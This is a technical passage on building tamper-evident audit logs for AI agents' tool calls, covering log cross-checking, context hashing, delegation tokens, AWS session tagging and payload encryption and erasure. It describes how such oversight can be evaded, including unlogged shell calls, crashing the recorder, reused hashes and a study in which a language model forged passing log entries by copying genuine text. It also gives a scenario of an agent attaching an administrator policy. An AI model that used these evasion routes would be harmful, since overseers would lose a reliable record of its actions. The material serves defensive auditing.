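The crash is the hardest outcome to interpret. As with a timeout, the cloud service may already have attached the policy, and the proxy can't determine from the closed connection whether it did. Setting "executed" to true is cautious, but an investigator could misread it as proof that the role changed.

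An audit record should list the outcome as "unknown" until someone checks the role's policies in the cloud account, and the result of that check should go into a new entry. The agent shouldn't simply try again. Attaching the same policy twice does no further harm, but a second attempt to create an access key could leave two working keys, one of which nobody is tracking.

The proxy handles only local servers that use standard input and output, so remote servers need a bridge. An agent with direct shell access can run the cloud provider's command-line program and leave no receipt. Any program under the same user account may be able to read a signing key stored on disk, so the proxy needs its own account or container. If a server falsely reports success, the proxy still signs a valid receipt for it. Each receipt includes the outcome and so can't be written until the call finishes, which means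 the proxy needs to write a separate entry before the call.

### Comparing two logs in both directions

Two logs reveal missing calls only if someone compares them. For a harness log and a gateway log, the procedure could be:

1. Choose the period and the kinds of calls that both logs should contain. Allow a few minutes at each end for late entries and differences between clocks.
2. Check the integrity of each log.
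3. Convert both logs to the same tool names and parameter format. Write down in advance which entries may legitimately appear in only one of them.
4. Match entries by correlation identifier, and use each entry only once. If an identifier is missing, match by tool, parameters and time, but mark the match as weaker.
5. Compare the parameters and outcomes within each matched pair.
6. List the gateway entries without a match in the harness log, then the harness entries without a match in the gateway log.
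7. Look for each unmatched call in a third record, such as the cloud service's log.

It is important that each entry in the outside log can support only one entry in the record. Dai and colleagues gave a language model their matching rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 attempts when it repeated a genuine sentence from the record. After the team added the one-entry limit, the model failed in all 50 further attempts.

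Suppose the deployment agent made these ten calls while repairing the release:

| Call | Tool | Harness log | Gateway log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Read build log | Yes | Yes |
| 112 | Read release settings | Yes | Yes |
| 113 | List role policies | Yes | Yes |
| 114 | Run shell command | Yes | **No** |
| 115 | Read bucket settings | Yes | Yes |
| 116 | Restart release | Yes | Yes |
| 117 | Read build log | Yes | Yes |
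| 118 | Attach role policy | **No** | Yes |
| 119 | Restart release | Yes | Yes |
| 120 | Check release status | Yes | Yes |

Each log has nine entries and an intact hash chain, so comparing totals would reveal nothing wrong. Matching the entries shows that call 118 appears only in the gateway log and call 114 only in the harness log.

Call 118 reached the gateway, so either the harness failed to record it or another program used the agent's connection. The cloud service's log can confirm whether the role changed, although matching tool calls to IAM records can be complicated. For call 114, the agent may have used a built-in shell that doesn't pass through the gateway, the gateway's recorder may have been down, or the harness may have recorded a command that never ran. The investigator should check the command and then the system it would have affected.

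An eleventh call that neither component recorded would not appear in the comparison, so the method works best when at least one of the two recorders is placed where every call has to pass.

### When the recorder is down

If the gateway's recorder fails, the operator can stop the agent's calls or let them continue without a record. An attacker has a reason to crash the recorder first if calls continue without it. If calls stop instead, anyone who can crash the recorder can halt every release, and this might happen when the agent is needed to repair something.

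Whether a call must wait for the log should probably depend on its type. A call that creates credentials, changes permissions or deletes data should wait until the recorder has safely stored the entry that precedes it. Routine reads can continue for a limited time while entries collect in a local queue. If a permission change can't wait, an engineer can make it under their own identity, and the cloud service will record who did it.

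"Safely stored" should mean on disk or on another machine, not just in memory. Son measured 0.73 microseconds to add an audit entry in memory and estimates about 1 millisecond to write one to permanent storage. Son's design therefore writes to memory first. It also starts a new hash chain after every restart, so a crash could destroy the latest entries without leaving a visible break. Writing to memory first makes sense for a system that handles thousands of small operations a second. In the running example, the cloud service took 634 milliseconds to answer, so nobody would notice an extra millisecond for permanent storage.

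The recorder may also fail after the call has gone out but before the result arrives. The gateway can no longer stop that call, so it should hold the agent's next change until it has recorded the outcome or marked it as unknown.

A recorder should also write a short entry at regular intervals, say every minute, even when the agent is idle. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the agent was idle or the recorder had failed. Losing the connection to an outside log is less serious. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow a recorder to deposit important records there as soon as the network permits, but until then the operator has the only copy.

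### What remote attestation would add

Even a well-placed gateway usually belongs to the operator, who could install a version that leaves out certain calls. Remote attestation lets someone else check which software a machine is running. When the machine starts, a protected chip stores hashes of the programs and settings that the machine loads. The chip signs these hashes with a key that never leaves it, and a verifier compares them with hashes of approved versions.

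Kühlewind and Birkholz would attach this evidence, or a reference to it, to the audit record. The record would then include a checkable claim about what was running, and how it was configured, when the agent acted. A customer could confirm that the gateway ran the published software with the agreed rules, and not a private version that skips calls to "attach role policy". If a machine can't supply the evidence, the record can show that it is missing.

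Someone still has to review the approved version and publish its hash, or the comparison means little. Approved software can also contain a bug that drops calls, and a check made at startup may miss an intruder who takes over later. Attestation also doesn't prove that every call went through the gateway, so the operator has to close the other routes. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or an operator that colludes with everyone else involved.

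A customer who distrusts the operator may find it simpler to run the gateway themselves or choose a third party to run it. The operator would then have to let whoever runs it handle its agents' calls, including any passwords or personal data in the parameters.

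## Hashing the context a call came from

The gateway's entry for the deployment agent's call has to describe where the call came from, regardless of who runs the gateway. A user name and a version number fit easily into an entry, but the agent's standing instructions, tool definitions and conversation so far can run to hundreds of pages, much of which stays the same from one call to the next. The record in the running example therefore contains a caller context hash, a short value computed from that text.

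No standard appears to define this term. Sharif's March 2026 draft comes closest, with three separate fields. One hash covers the input to the agent for a single action, and another covers the agent's configuration at the start of a session. The third field, `context_hash`, covers only what the agent hands over when it passes a decision to a person or a higher-ranking agent. The August 2026 revision also requires high-risk systems to write a record before any action that changes something outside them. It adds a fingerprint of an action's full, unredacted content, but the fingerprint doesn't cover where the request came from.

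Sharif's description of the configuration hash doesn't list the fields that go into it, so two operators could compute it from different fields. The example hash in the draft is probably a placeholder, because it begins with b5bb9d8014a0f9b1, the same digits as the SHA-256 hash of "foo" followed by a line break. Even a real hash wouldn't show readers which fields it is supposed to cover.

A caller context hash can be defined as a fixed-length value that a named component computes, by a published method, from a stated list of facts about a tool call's origin. An investigator can compare the hashes of two calls to see whether they came from the same context. The hash also commits the operator to that context, because anyone who later receives the full text can check it against the hash the recorder saved at the time.

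### From context to hash

The recorder can build the hash in four steps:

1. Collect the values of the fields on the published list.
2. Convert them to bytes with a canonical serialization, a set of rules that turns the same data into the same bytes every time.
3. Put a label in front that states the purpose and version of the hash.
4. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the result, or an HMAC if outsiders shouldn't be able to test guesses about the fields.

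Serialization needs the most care. Programs often exchange data as JSON, a text format that allows the same content to be written in many ways. If the harness writes the role before the policy and the gateway writes the policy first, the two texts mean the same thing but have unrelated SHA-256 hashes.

A common remedy is RFC 8785, the specification by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. JCS removes optional spaces, writes each number in one fixed way, sorts the names in every object and encodes the result as UTF-8. It deals with some differences and leaves others alone:

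| What differs | One form | Another form | Same bytes after JCS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of names | `{"role":"r1","policy":"p1"}` | `{"policy":"p1","role":"r1"}` | Yes |
| Number format | `4.50` | `4.5` | Yes |
| Escaped letter | `"\u0042"` | `"B"` | Yes |
| Unicode form of "é" | One character (bytes c3 a9) | "e" and a combining accent (bytes 65 cc 81) | No |
| Order of a list | `["read","write"]` | `["write","read"]` | No |

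Where the last column is "No", equivalent data gets different hashes. If the ticket system and the identity system store an engineer named José in different Unicode forms, one person will look like two. A plain identifier such as "engineer-042" avoids this. For lists whose order has no meaning, such as permissions, the recorder should sort the items before serializing them. It should leave the conversation unchanged, since an attacker may have hidden something in characters that look identical on screen.

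JCS can also lead to two different identifiers having the same hash. Its numbers must fit a common floating-point format that can't represent every integer above about nine quadrillion, so many programs will read 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require designers to write such numbers as text.

Text can also change if a program interprets it on arrival. In an example from the specification, a program that recognises dates and large integers turns "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" into "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z" and "055" into "55". A harness and a gateway written in different languages could therefore compute different hashes for a context that nobody altered, and an investigator could mistake the mismatch for tampering. The operator should run both programs on the same test data before anyone relies on the comparison.

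Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules for numbers and the order of names, and say it avoids JSON's problems with numbers, name order and Unicode. That seems right for name order and large integers, which CBOR can store exactly up to 64 bits. But it doesn't convert between Unicode forms either, and it treats the integer 1 and the decimal 1.0 as different unless the designer adds a rule.

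Either format works if every component uses the same one. JCS seems the better default for a log that outsiders will check, because they can read the serialized text. Neither is necessary for a file that the recorder stores once and never rewrites, because checkers can hash the stored bytes.

The label might be `caller-context:v1:configuration`, where `caller-context` is the purpose and `v1` is the version. Without the purpose, someone could pass off the hash of a tool's parameters as the hash of a context. The version matters when the operator adds a field to the list, because every hash then changes even though the agent is the same. The recorder should include the label in the hashed bytes and write it next to the hash, so that a checker knows which rules to apply.

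If the recorder uses an HMAC, replacing the key changes the hash that a given context produces. The record therefore needs a key identifier, and investigators can't directly compare hashes made before and after the change.

### Separate hashes for authority, configuration and conversation

A single hash of the whole context commits the operator to that context, but it can't show which calls came from similar contexts. The conversation grows with every turn, since each tool result becomes part of the context for the next call. If the deployment agent makes its ten calls one after another, they will have ten different hashes. An eleventh call from another user with other instructions would also have a different hash, so comparing the hashes wouldn't show that this call was unusual.

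Three hashes solve this by grouping the fields according to how often they change.

| Hash | Fields | When it changes | Who can supply the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | User, agent, grant, scope, cloud role and chain of delegation | When someone gives, narrows or withdraws permission | The gateway, from tokens it has verified |
| Configuration | Agent code, model, standing instructions and tool definitions | When someone updates or edits the agent | The gateway for tools it provides; the harness for the rest |
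| Conversation | Session identifier and every message the model has received | At every turn | The harness, or a model provider that keeps copies |

The ten calls would then have one authority hash, one configuration hash and up to ten conversation hashes. If another engineer used the same agent, only the authority and conversation hashes would differ. The example record can keep its single caller context hash as a hash of all three, as long as it also lists them separately.

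The designer should leave out of the hash anything that changes for administrative reasons. *AgentCap* (2026), which proposes signed tokens for agents' permissions, puts thirteen items in each token. The agent, action, resource and declared intent describe the authority it grants. The token's identifier, issue time, expiry and reference to an audit record can change whenever the agent gets a new token, even if its permissions stay the same. Those items belong in the record as readable fields. If the standing instructions contain today's date, the recorder should replace it with a fixed marker before hashing, or the configuration will appear to change every day.

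Authority can also change legitimately during a task. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a separate record for each such change, with the old permissions, the new ones and the cause. In their example, a user's approval lets the agent write to a calendar it could previously only read. The authority hash would change at the same moment, so an investigator who sees the hash change can look for a matching record. A change without a matching record needs an explanation.

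For the conversation, the recorder can build a chain. With H as the hash function, s as the session identifier and m_n as the nth message:

- v_0 = H(label, s)
- v_n = H(v_(n-1), m_n)

The recorder only needs to hash the new message at each turn. A checker with the stored messages can also work out how much of the conversation the model had received before each call. If the model requests several calls in one reply, they correctly share one conversation hash. Many harnesses shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary. When this happens, the recorder should start a new chain from the shortened text and note the change, because the model no longer receives the original messages.

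### A change in the tool definition

Suppose the definition of "attach role policy" has a setting called `listed_policies_only`. When the setting is `true`, the tool accepts only policies from a short list. On 2 October an engineer changes it to `false` but leaves the tool's version number at 1.4.0. Three days later, the deployment agent can choose the administrator policy.

JCS serializes the value of this setting as the letters `true` or `false`. Without a label, their SHA-256 hashes are:

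| Date | Value | SHA-256 in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | `true` | `b5bea41b6c623f7c09f1bf24dcae58ebab3c0cdd90ad966bc43a45b44867e12b` |
| 5 October | `false` | `fcbcf165908dd18a9e49f7ff27810176db8e9f63b4352213741664245224f8aa` |

Anyone can check these values by hashing the letters alone, without quotation marks or a line break. A full configuration hash also covers the label, the model, the instructions and the rest of each tool definition. This Python program computes one for a small configuration before and after the change:

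```python
import hashlib
import json

def context_hash(purpose, fields):
    text = json.dumps(fields, sort_keys=True,
                      separators=(",", ":"), ensure_ascii=False)
    labelled = "caller-context:v1:" + purpose + "\n" + text
    return hashlib.sha256(labelled.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

config = {
    "model": "example-model-2026-08",
    "instructions": "Repair failing releases.",
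    "tools": [{
        "name": "attach_role_policy",
        "version": "1.4.0",
        "listed_policies_only": True
    }]
}

print(context_hash("configuration", config))
config["tools"][0]["listed_policies_only"] = False
print(context_hash("configuration", config))
```

The program prints two different values. Python's serializer gives the same result as JCS here because the names are plain English and there are no decimal numbers. Python's would write 1.0 where JCS writes 1, so a production recorder should use a tested JCS library.

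If the engineer had changed nothing else, calls from 1 and 5 October would have the same authority hash. An investigator comparing them would find the same user, grant and tool version, but a different configuration hash. The investigator would then only need to compare the two stored configurations to find the setting that the engineer changed.

### When a matching hash misleads

The investigator can make that comparison only if the operator kept both versions, since a hash alone can't restore the text. Keeping configurations takes little space, because the operator can store each distinct version once under its hash. Copying a 40-kilobyte configuration into 10,000 audit records would take 400 megabytes. Storing it once and putting its 32-byte hash in each record would take about 360 kilobytes. Conversations are larger and more sensitive, so they need the same protection as other payloads.

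A matching hash, like a valid signature, doesn't prove that the context was true. The gateway should therefore take as many fields as it can from sources it has checked itself, such as the signed token and its own copy of the tool definitions. It has to rely on the harness for the conversation unless it also handles the traffic to the model. The record should identify the component that supplied each group of fields, because an investigator will trust the authority hash more than the conversation hash.

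The hash also doesn't show what caused the call. The conversation may contain the engineer's request, a planted instruction and a misleading error message, and the hash commits to all of them equally. A model can make different calls in response to the same context. Other code inside the harness could even have made the call without the model and attached the current hash.

### Carrying context from one agent to another

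Suppose the deployment agent hands the role change to a specialised permissions agent. If the permissions agent identifies itself only by its own name, the gateway can't connect the call with the engineer. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an outside party in such a case should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent is acting for, and that the agent has permission for the action.

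OAuth token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, can carry this information. The deployment agent sends its token to the authorization server and requests a new one for the next step. If the rules permit it, the server issues a token that still identifies the engineer as the subject. Its `act` (actor) field identifies the current agent and can contain the earlier actors nested inside it. The gateway can take the chain "engineer, deployment agent, permissions agent" from this token and include it in the authority hash. Under RFC 8693, the earlier actors are informational only, so a service bases its access decision on the subject and the current actor.

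Each hand-off should also reduce what the next agent may do. *AgentCap* expresses this as conditions on a new token and its parent. The action and the resource must stay the same, the number of permitted calls can't grow, and the expiry can't move later. The number of further hand-offs allowed must fall each time, so no chain can continue indefinitely. An investigator can recheck these conditions in the log. For instance, a delegated token that expires later than its parent points to a faulty or forged delegation.

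These rules don't stop an intruder who steals an agent's session from producing the same caller context hash for a malicious call, because nothing in the hash is secret from the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that limits the damage by tying each token to the identity of the program that receives it. A thief who copies the token to another machine can't use it, and only the intended program can delegate it further. An intruder who controls that program can still use and delegate the token, and the log will contain the expected context.

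Inside one organisation, a request may pass through many services before it has any effect. A transaction token is a short-lived signed token that describes one request and travels with it from service to service. Kasselman and colleagues suggest it as one way for an agent to exchange its usual credential for one meant for a particular environment. They also describe a proof token, which the agent signs with its own key for a particular message. The proof token contains a hash of the agent's identity token and can contain hashes of other tokens, such as the transaction token.

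Those hashes let a receiver check that the tokens belong together, which is close to what a caller context hash does for authority. However, they cover only the tokens, not the model, instructions or conversation. Kasselman and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to replay a signed message elsewhere, and recommend giving each token a short lifetime, a named recipient and a unique identifier.

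Kühlewind and Birkholz add an audit context for matching records. In one version, the access token contains an `audit` field with an identifier for the whole workflow, the identifier of the event that led to the request, and a simple list of the actors so far. In another, web requests carry similar information in headers such as `Audit-Trace-ID` and `Audit-Parent-ID`. The field names are provisional. Neither version includes a caller context hash, so an operator would have to add one.

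The authorization server signs the token, whereas any service on the route can usually rewrite an ordinary header. But a token used for many calls can't identify the event that preceded each one. A sensible approach is to take the user and delegation chain from the token and use the headers only to find related records.

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company could blame another. Sharif requires the record of every delegation to contain a hash of the task description. If the recipient also logs a hash of the description it received, an investigator can compare the two. If the hashes match between the user's agent and the agency but differ between the agency and the airline, the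 discrepancy arose between the agency and the airline. The stored descriptions would then show whether the agency asked for the wrong fare. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the search easier by having the receiving agent's log include the hash of the event in the sender's log that triggered the request.

Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that passing the context to another company reveals who took part earlier, roughly how large the workflow is and how its steps are connected. They suggest replacing the list of actors at the company's boundary with an opaque identifier and keeping the record of what it stands for inside the company. In a dispute, only one of the parties could then explain the identifier. If the identifier were an HMAC over the workflow identifier and the list, the company could later disclose the list and the HMAC key, and the other side could check that they match the value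 it received at the time.

### Getting the hash into the cloud log

The hash also belongs in the cloud provider's log, the record the agent can influence least. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program takes on a role by sending an AssumeRole request, which returns temporary credentials for a session. AWS's *AssumeRole* reference describes three values the program can attach to this session, and investigators can find them in CloudTrail, AWS's request log.

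| Value | Maximum length | If the program takes on another role from this session |
|---|---|---|
| Role session name | 64 characters | The new session needs its own name |
| Source identity | 64 characters | It stays the same |
| Value of a session tag | 256 characters | It stays the same if the program marked the tag as transitive |

A SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal has 64 characters, so it fills the session name or the source identity and leaves no room for a label or an identifier. Base64url, which uses letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, needs only 43. Ordinary Base64 is unsuitable because it can contain a slash, which AWS doesn't accept in these two fields. In ordinary Base64, the hash that begins with fcbc in the example above would start with a slash.

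With the call's identifier in front, that hash gives the following session name, which has 52 characters:

`call-118._LzxZZCN0YqeSff_J4EBdtuOn2O0NSITdBZkJFIk-Ko`

A real session name would contain the hash of the full caller context instead of a single setting. The source identity could contain the engineer's pseudonym and the authority hash. For example, "engineer-042", a dot and a 43-character hash take up 56 characters. The readable identifier is worth the space because someone responding to an incident can find out whom to call without looking up a hash.

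In a sample event from AWS's *CloudTrail* page, the session name appears at the end of the role's identifier, so an investigator could search for "call-118" and find the request that attached the administrator policy. Session tags have room for all three hashes, but they may be harder to use because the investigator may first have to find the event that opened the session. AWS also rejects the AssumeRole request if the tags and session policies together are too large.

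The program sets these values once, when the session begins. A session lasts an hour by default and at least 15 minutes, during which the conversation hash will change repeatedly. For routine calls, the gateway can use the configuration hash and open a new session whenever the configuration or authority changes. IAM calls are rare enough that the gateway can open a new session for each one, which takes one extra request and allows a name like the one above.

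The gateway should also be the only component allowed to assume the role. An administrator can configure a role so that AWS refuses a session without a source identity, but AWS can't verify that a hash is correct. An agent allowed to send the AssumeRole request itself could reuse a hash from the day before.

The source identity is especially useful after the deployment agent has made its mistake. If the agent switches from its own role to the one that now has administrator rights, the source identity still carries the engineer's pseudonym and the authority hash. Calls made with a permanent access key that the agent creates don't carry them, because those calls don't belong to the session. AWS (2021) says that CloudTrail logs the source identity for "most actions", so an entry without one is not proof of tampering.

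If the role belongs to another company's account, that company can read the session name in its own logs. A vendor that uses one configuration for all its customers would leave the same hash in every customer's account, and two customers who compared logs could tell that they use the same agent. An HMAC with a different key for each customer prevents this, and the vendor can give each customer its own key.

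## Protecting and storing the parameters

Another company that finds a context hash in its logs can learn little from it, but an investigator will eventually need the original text, along with the call's parameters and results. In the running example, the parameters are two short names that anyone may read, but many tool calls carry more sensitive data.

### What full capture collects

A recorder that saves the full results of tool calls also saves any credentials and personal data they contain. If the deployment agent's next call creates an AWS access key for the repaired release, the reply includes the secret half of the key, which AWS never shows again, and the recorder would then hold a working credential. If the agent opens a settings file to find out why a release fails, the result may include a database password. A query to the customer database might return the names and addresses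 of 500 people when the agent needed only one person's. For agents that handle email and documents, the results can also include contracts, medical letters and anything else people attach.

Each system the agent works on has its own access rules. The recorder copies full parameters and results from all of these systems into the payload store, where those rules don't apply. A thief could therefore learn more from the payload store than from any single system.

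Some secrets never need to reach the log. In Kodathala's design, the agent refers to each credential by name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after allowing the call. If the recorder saves the parameters before this step, it stores only the name, such as "release-db" for a password, which is usually all an investigator needs. Secrets returned in results, such as a new access key, need similar treatment. The gateway could store the key and return only a name for it, which would also keep the key away from the model.

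### Five ways to store a payload

For everything else the designer has five main options. A digest, in the table, is the output of a hash function.

| Treatment | What an investigator keeps | What a thief gains from a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | Everything | Everything |
| Pattern-based redaction | Everything the patterns don't match | Any secret or name in a format the patterns miss |
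| Plain hash | A way to test a guess, or to confirm a copy found elsewhere | The same test, which is enough to recover short or predictable values |
| Keyed hash, or hash with a secret salt | The same test, while the key or salt survives | With a keyed hash, which values repeat; with a secret salt, almost nothing |
| Encrypted payload, with only a digest in the log | Everything, while the decryption key survives | The size and time of each payload, and whatever the digest gives away |

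An operator can combine them, for instance by redacting live credentials and encrypting the rest.

### Redaction by pattern and by field

Halo-record, Kuan's logging package, never writes raw arguments into a record. According to Help Net Security, it hashes the values and keeps a summary, redacted using patterns that match common formats of secrets and personal data.

Patterns work well for values with a distinctive shape. The identifier of a permanent AWS access key begins with "AKIA", so a simple pattern finds it. The secret half of the key is harder to find because it is 40 characters long and has no fixed beginning. A pattern for any 40-character string would catch it, but would also catch 40-character Git commit identifiers, which appear often in a release agent's calls. A more careful pattern could exclude commit identifiers but still could not reliably distinguish a key from encoded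 data. General patterns also cannot find a password that is an ordinary word, such as "bluebird", in the middle of a sentence.

Redaction by field avoids much of this guesswork. The designer marks a field such as `new_password` as secret in the tool's definition, and the recorder replaces its value whatever it looks like. This fails for free text and shell commands, where a password can appear anywhere. It seems best to use both methods and still protect the redacted parameters as if they contained a secret.

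The recorder must redact secrets before it hashes and saves the entry, since removing a password afterwards would change the record and break the hash chain. It should also note which rule removed which field, so that an investigator can tell a redacted value from an empty one. For IAM calls, the rules should never redact the role, policy or account. Redaction is permanent, and if a rule removed the policy's name, the operator would be no better off than if it had never logged the parameters.

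### Guessing the value behind a hash

A thief can recover parameters from a plain hash by hashing guesses until one matches. Sharif requires this kind of hash, relying on two properties that make it look safer than redaction: it treats every value alike, and nobody can run SHA-256 backwards.

Suppose a support agent looks up customers by a nine-digit number, and the log contains this hash of one number:

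`15e2b0d3c33891ebb0f1ef609ec419420c20e320ce94c65fbc8c3312448eb225`

There are a billion possible numbers, from 000000000 to 999999999. A computer that tries a billion hashes per second gets through all of them in one second, and needs half a second on average. In this case it would find 123456789. Other values take more or less time at the same speed:

| Value | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
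|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 ready-made policies | 1,000 | 1 microsecond |
| A date of birth in the past 100 years | About 36,500 | 37 microseconds |
| A nine-digit number | 1 billion | 1 second |
| Eight random lower-case letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | 47 minutes |
| Twelve random letters and digits, with capitals | 3.2 × 10²¹ | About 100,000 years |

A plain hash therefore protects a long random password fairly well but barely protects a customer number. In practice the recorder hashes a whole set of parameters, including the field names, but this adds little difficulty for a thief who knows the tool's definition. In the running example, someone who knows the role's name would need at most 1,000 guesses to find the administrator policy.

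A deliberately slow hash function, like those websites use for passwords, can't make up for a small number of possible values, though designers sometimes try it. If each guess took a tenth of a second, a billion guesses would take one processor three years, but a thief who rented 1,000 processors would finish in 28 hours. The recorder would also have to spend a tenth of a second on every call it logged.

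A salt is a random value that the recorder hashes together with the payload. For a payload p and a salt s, the digest is:

d = H(s, p)

If the recorder stores the salt next to the digest, the thief can include the salt in each guess and again find a customer number in one second. Using a different salt in each record does stop the thief from attacking many records at once. One pass through the billion numbers would reveal the customer in each of a million unsalted records, whereas salted records would take a million passes, or about 12 days, which is still too little time to protect them.

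The salt has to be secret to prevent guessing altogether. The recorder can generate 32 random bytes for each payload, encrypt them together with the payload and put only the digest in the log. A thief with a copy of the log would have to guess the salt as well as the customer number, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible salts. This Python function computes such a digest:

```python
import hashlib
import secrets

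def payload_digest(payload):
    salt = secrets.token_bytes(32)
    labelled = b"payload:v1\n" + salt + payload
    return salt, hashlib.sha256(labelled).hexdigest()
```

The operator can later give an auditor the payload and the salt for one record. The auditor recomputes the digest and learns nothing about any other record. The operator can't substitute a different payload by inventing a new salt, because that would require finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 value.

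An HMAC, a keyed hash, prevents a thief who lacks the key from testing guesses at the original values. If the whole log uses one key, the same customer number always gives the same HMAC value, so an investigator who holds the key can find every call about one customer without decrypting anything. But a thief can count repeated values even without the key. If one value appears in most of the records from a release agent, it probably represents the name of the production environment. Anyone with the key can test guesses against the entire log, whether a thief who stole it or an outside auditor who received it to check one record.

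Secret salts therefore suit payload digests. Keyed hashes are worth their extra risk for a few fields investigators must be able to search, provided the key is stored separately from the log.

### Encrypting each payload under its own key

An investigator can't read the parameters from hashes alone, so the operator also needs to keep the encrypted payload. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the log holds a small record of each event with its number, the time, the tool's name and a hash of the payload. The recorder encrypts the payload and stores it elsewhere, and the hash chain covers only the event records.

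If one key encrypted every payload, an auditor who needed three events out of a thousand would get access to all thousand. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by giving each event its own key. They use HKDF, a standard function that derives new keys from a secret and a label and that nobody can run backwards. The log is divided into epochs, groups of consecutive events. For event i in epoch t, the recorder computes:

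- K_t = HKDF(master secret, epoch t)
- k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, event i)

The recorder encrypts the event's payload with k_(t,i). If an auditor asks about the administrator policy, the operator gives them that event's key. The auditor decrypts the payload, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the event record, then checks that the event record belongs to the log. The auditor can't use the key to decrypt any other event's payload, because they can't derive K_t from it.

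The protection depends on the operator disclosing only event keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains the epoch key K_t, for instance through a court order, can derive the key of every event in that epoch. Most of their tests used epochs of 100 events, so a court that obtained the epoch key to read the administrator policy could also read 99 other payloads, which might concern other customers. Shorter epochs reduce this number, but anyone who obtains the master secret can read the payloads in every epoch.

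A simpler design removes the shared secret. The recorder generates a random key for each payload and stores it, encrypted, in a separate key table. Two million 32-byte keys a day take up 64 megabytes, or about 12 gigabytes over half a year, which is small compared with the payloads. A hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them, can hold the key that protects the table. Under any key scheme, a court could still order the operator to decrypt everything, and the operator would need a lawyer to argue for a narrower order.

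The event record in the paper's design contains an unsalted hash of the payload, so a thief could try the guessing attack on a predictable payload without breaking the encryption. A salted hash of the original payload would prevent this. Hashing the encrypted payload would too, since nobody can guess the ciphertext, but it would allow a deception that the salted hash prevents. With some common encryption methods, including AES-GCM, a dishonest operator can construct one ciphertext that decrypts to two different messages under two different keys. The operator could then show the auditor the read-only policy and the customer the administrator policy, both with a matching hash.

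With encryption, the operator can also obstruct an investigation by losing the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that letting outsiders verify a log doesn't give them the payloads or the keys, and that the parties need a separate arrangement for those. A customer who may end up in a dispute with the operator should settle this in the contract. One option is for one third party to hold an encrypted copy of the payloads and a second to hold the keys.

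### Erasing a payload without breaking the chain

The operator will eventually have to delete some logged data, because a person requests it or the retention period ends, but deleting an entry from a hash chain looks exactly like tampering.

Sharif deals with this by replacing the entry with a "tombstone". The tombstone keeps the original identifier, time and link to the previous record, and adds a reason for the deletion and the hash of the deleted record. The next record's link no longer matches the tombstone's contents, so a checker compares the link with the stored hash instead and accepts the break if they match. This makes forgery too easy, because an intruder could hide the administrator policy by replacing its record with a tombstone that cites a data protection request and contains the old hash. A checker following the rule would accept this as a lawful deletion. The draft lets the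 tombstone keep the old record's signature, but that signature covers the deleted contents and can't authenticate the new ones.

It is safer to design the record so that nobody ever has to change it. If the record contains only a digest of the payload, the chain depends on the digest and not on the payload. With r_i for a record and h_i for its link in the chain:

- r_i = (time, tool, outcome, d_i), where d_i = H(s_i, p_i)
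- h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

The operator can destroy p_i and s_i without changing any h_i. A checker can still confirm that the call took place, when it happened and what the outcome was, but nobody can recover the parameters.

Crypto-erasure makes data unreadable by destroying its encryption key instead of the data. This helps when copies survive in backups or the storage doesn't allow deletion. For example, an operator might keep payloads on write-once storage to stop an intruder from wiping them. The operator can't delete one person's data from there, but can destroy the key, leaving the file unreadable. The key table must then allow deletion, and its backups must expire quickly, or someone could restore the key.

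Kodathala uses the term for something slightly different. Kodathala's gateway encrypts all its sensitive columns under one master key. To erase old payloads, it empties the encrypted columns, marks the rows as redacted and records the redaction in the chain. The chain still verifies because each row's hash covers digests and decisions, not the encrypted columns. But the gateway keeps the master key, so anyone with that key and an old backup could still read the erased payloads. The gateway also represents a message by its plain SHA-256 hash. If that hash stays in the row, someone could recover a short or predictable message by guessing.

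The design of Bindschaedler and colleagues has a related problem. They warn that deleting an event's key isn't enough, because the operator can derive it again from the epoch key. They require the operator to destroy the epoch key too, either immediately or after re-encrypting the other events' keys. But the operator can also derive the epoch key from the master secret, so really erasing one event would require re-encrypting every payload worth keeping and then destroying the master secret. Storing random keys in a table makes erasure much easier, because the operator can delete one key without affecting the rest.

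Erasure gets harder when a payload concerns several people. If a query returned 500 customers and one of them asks for deletion, destroying the key would also remove the evidence about the other 499. The operator could decrypt the payload, remove that customer and re-encrypt the rest, but the new version wouldn't match the old digest. The operator should then add a new record with the new version's digest and a reference to the old record. An auditor would still have to trust that the operator removed only that customer. Saving the query text and the customers' internal identifiers instead of the rows is better because it avoids the problem.

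A company facing a lawsuit may want to erase evidence, so the log should record each erasure, along with the request behind it and the two people who approved it. The operator should also suspend erasure for payloads needed for an investigation or court case. An erased IAM payload is especially suspicious, because role and policy names rarely give anyone grounds for a privacy request.

### How data protection law treats hashes and encrypted data

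The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people the right to have their data erased unless, for example, the organisation is legally required to keep it or needs it for a legal claim. Security logging is a sound purpose, but it justifies saving the parameters of a permission change much more easily than saving whole customer tables in case someone wants them later.

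Hashed or encrypted data mostly still falls under these rules. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, sets out the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, dated 7 July 2026 and open for comment until 30 October. Data is anonymous for an organisation only if there is an insignificant chance that the organisation could identify someone by means it is reasonably likely to use. Those means include decryption methods that another party controls. An operator that holds the key to its payload store can identify the people in it, so the encrypted payloads remain personal data.

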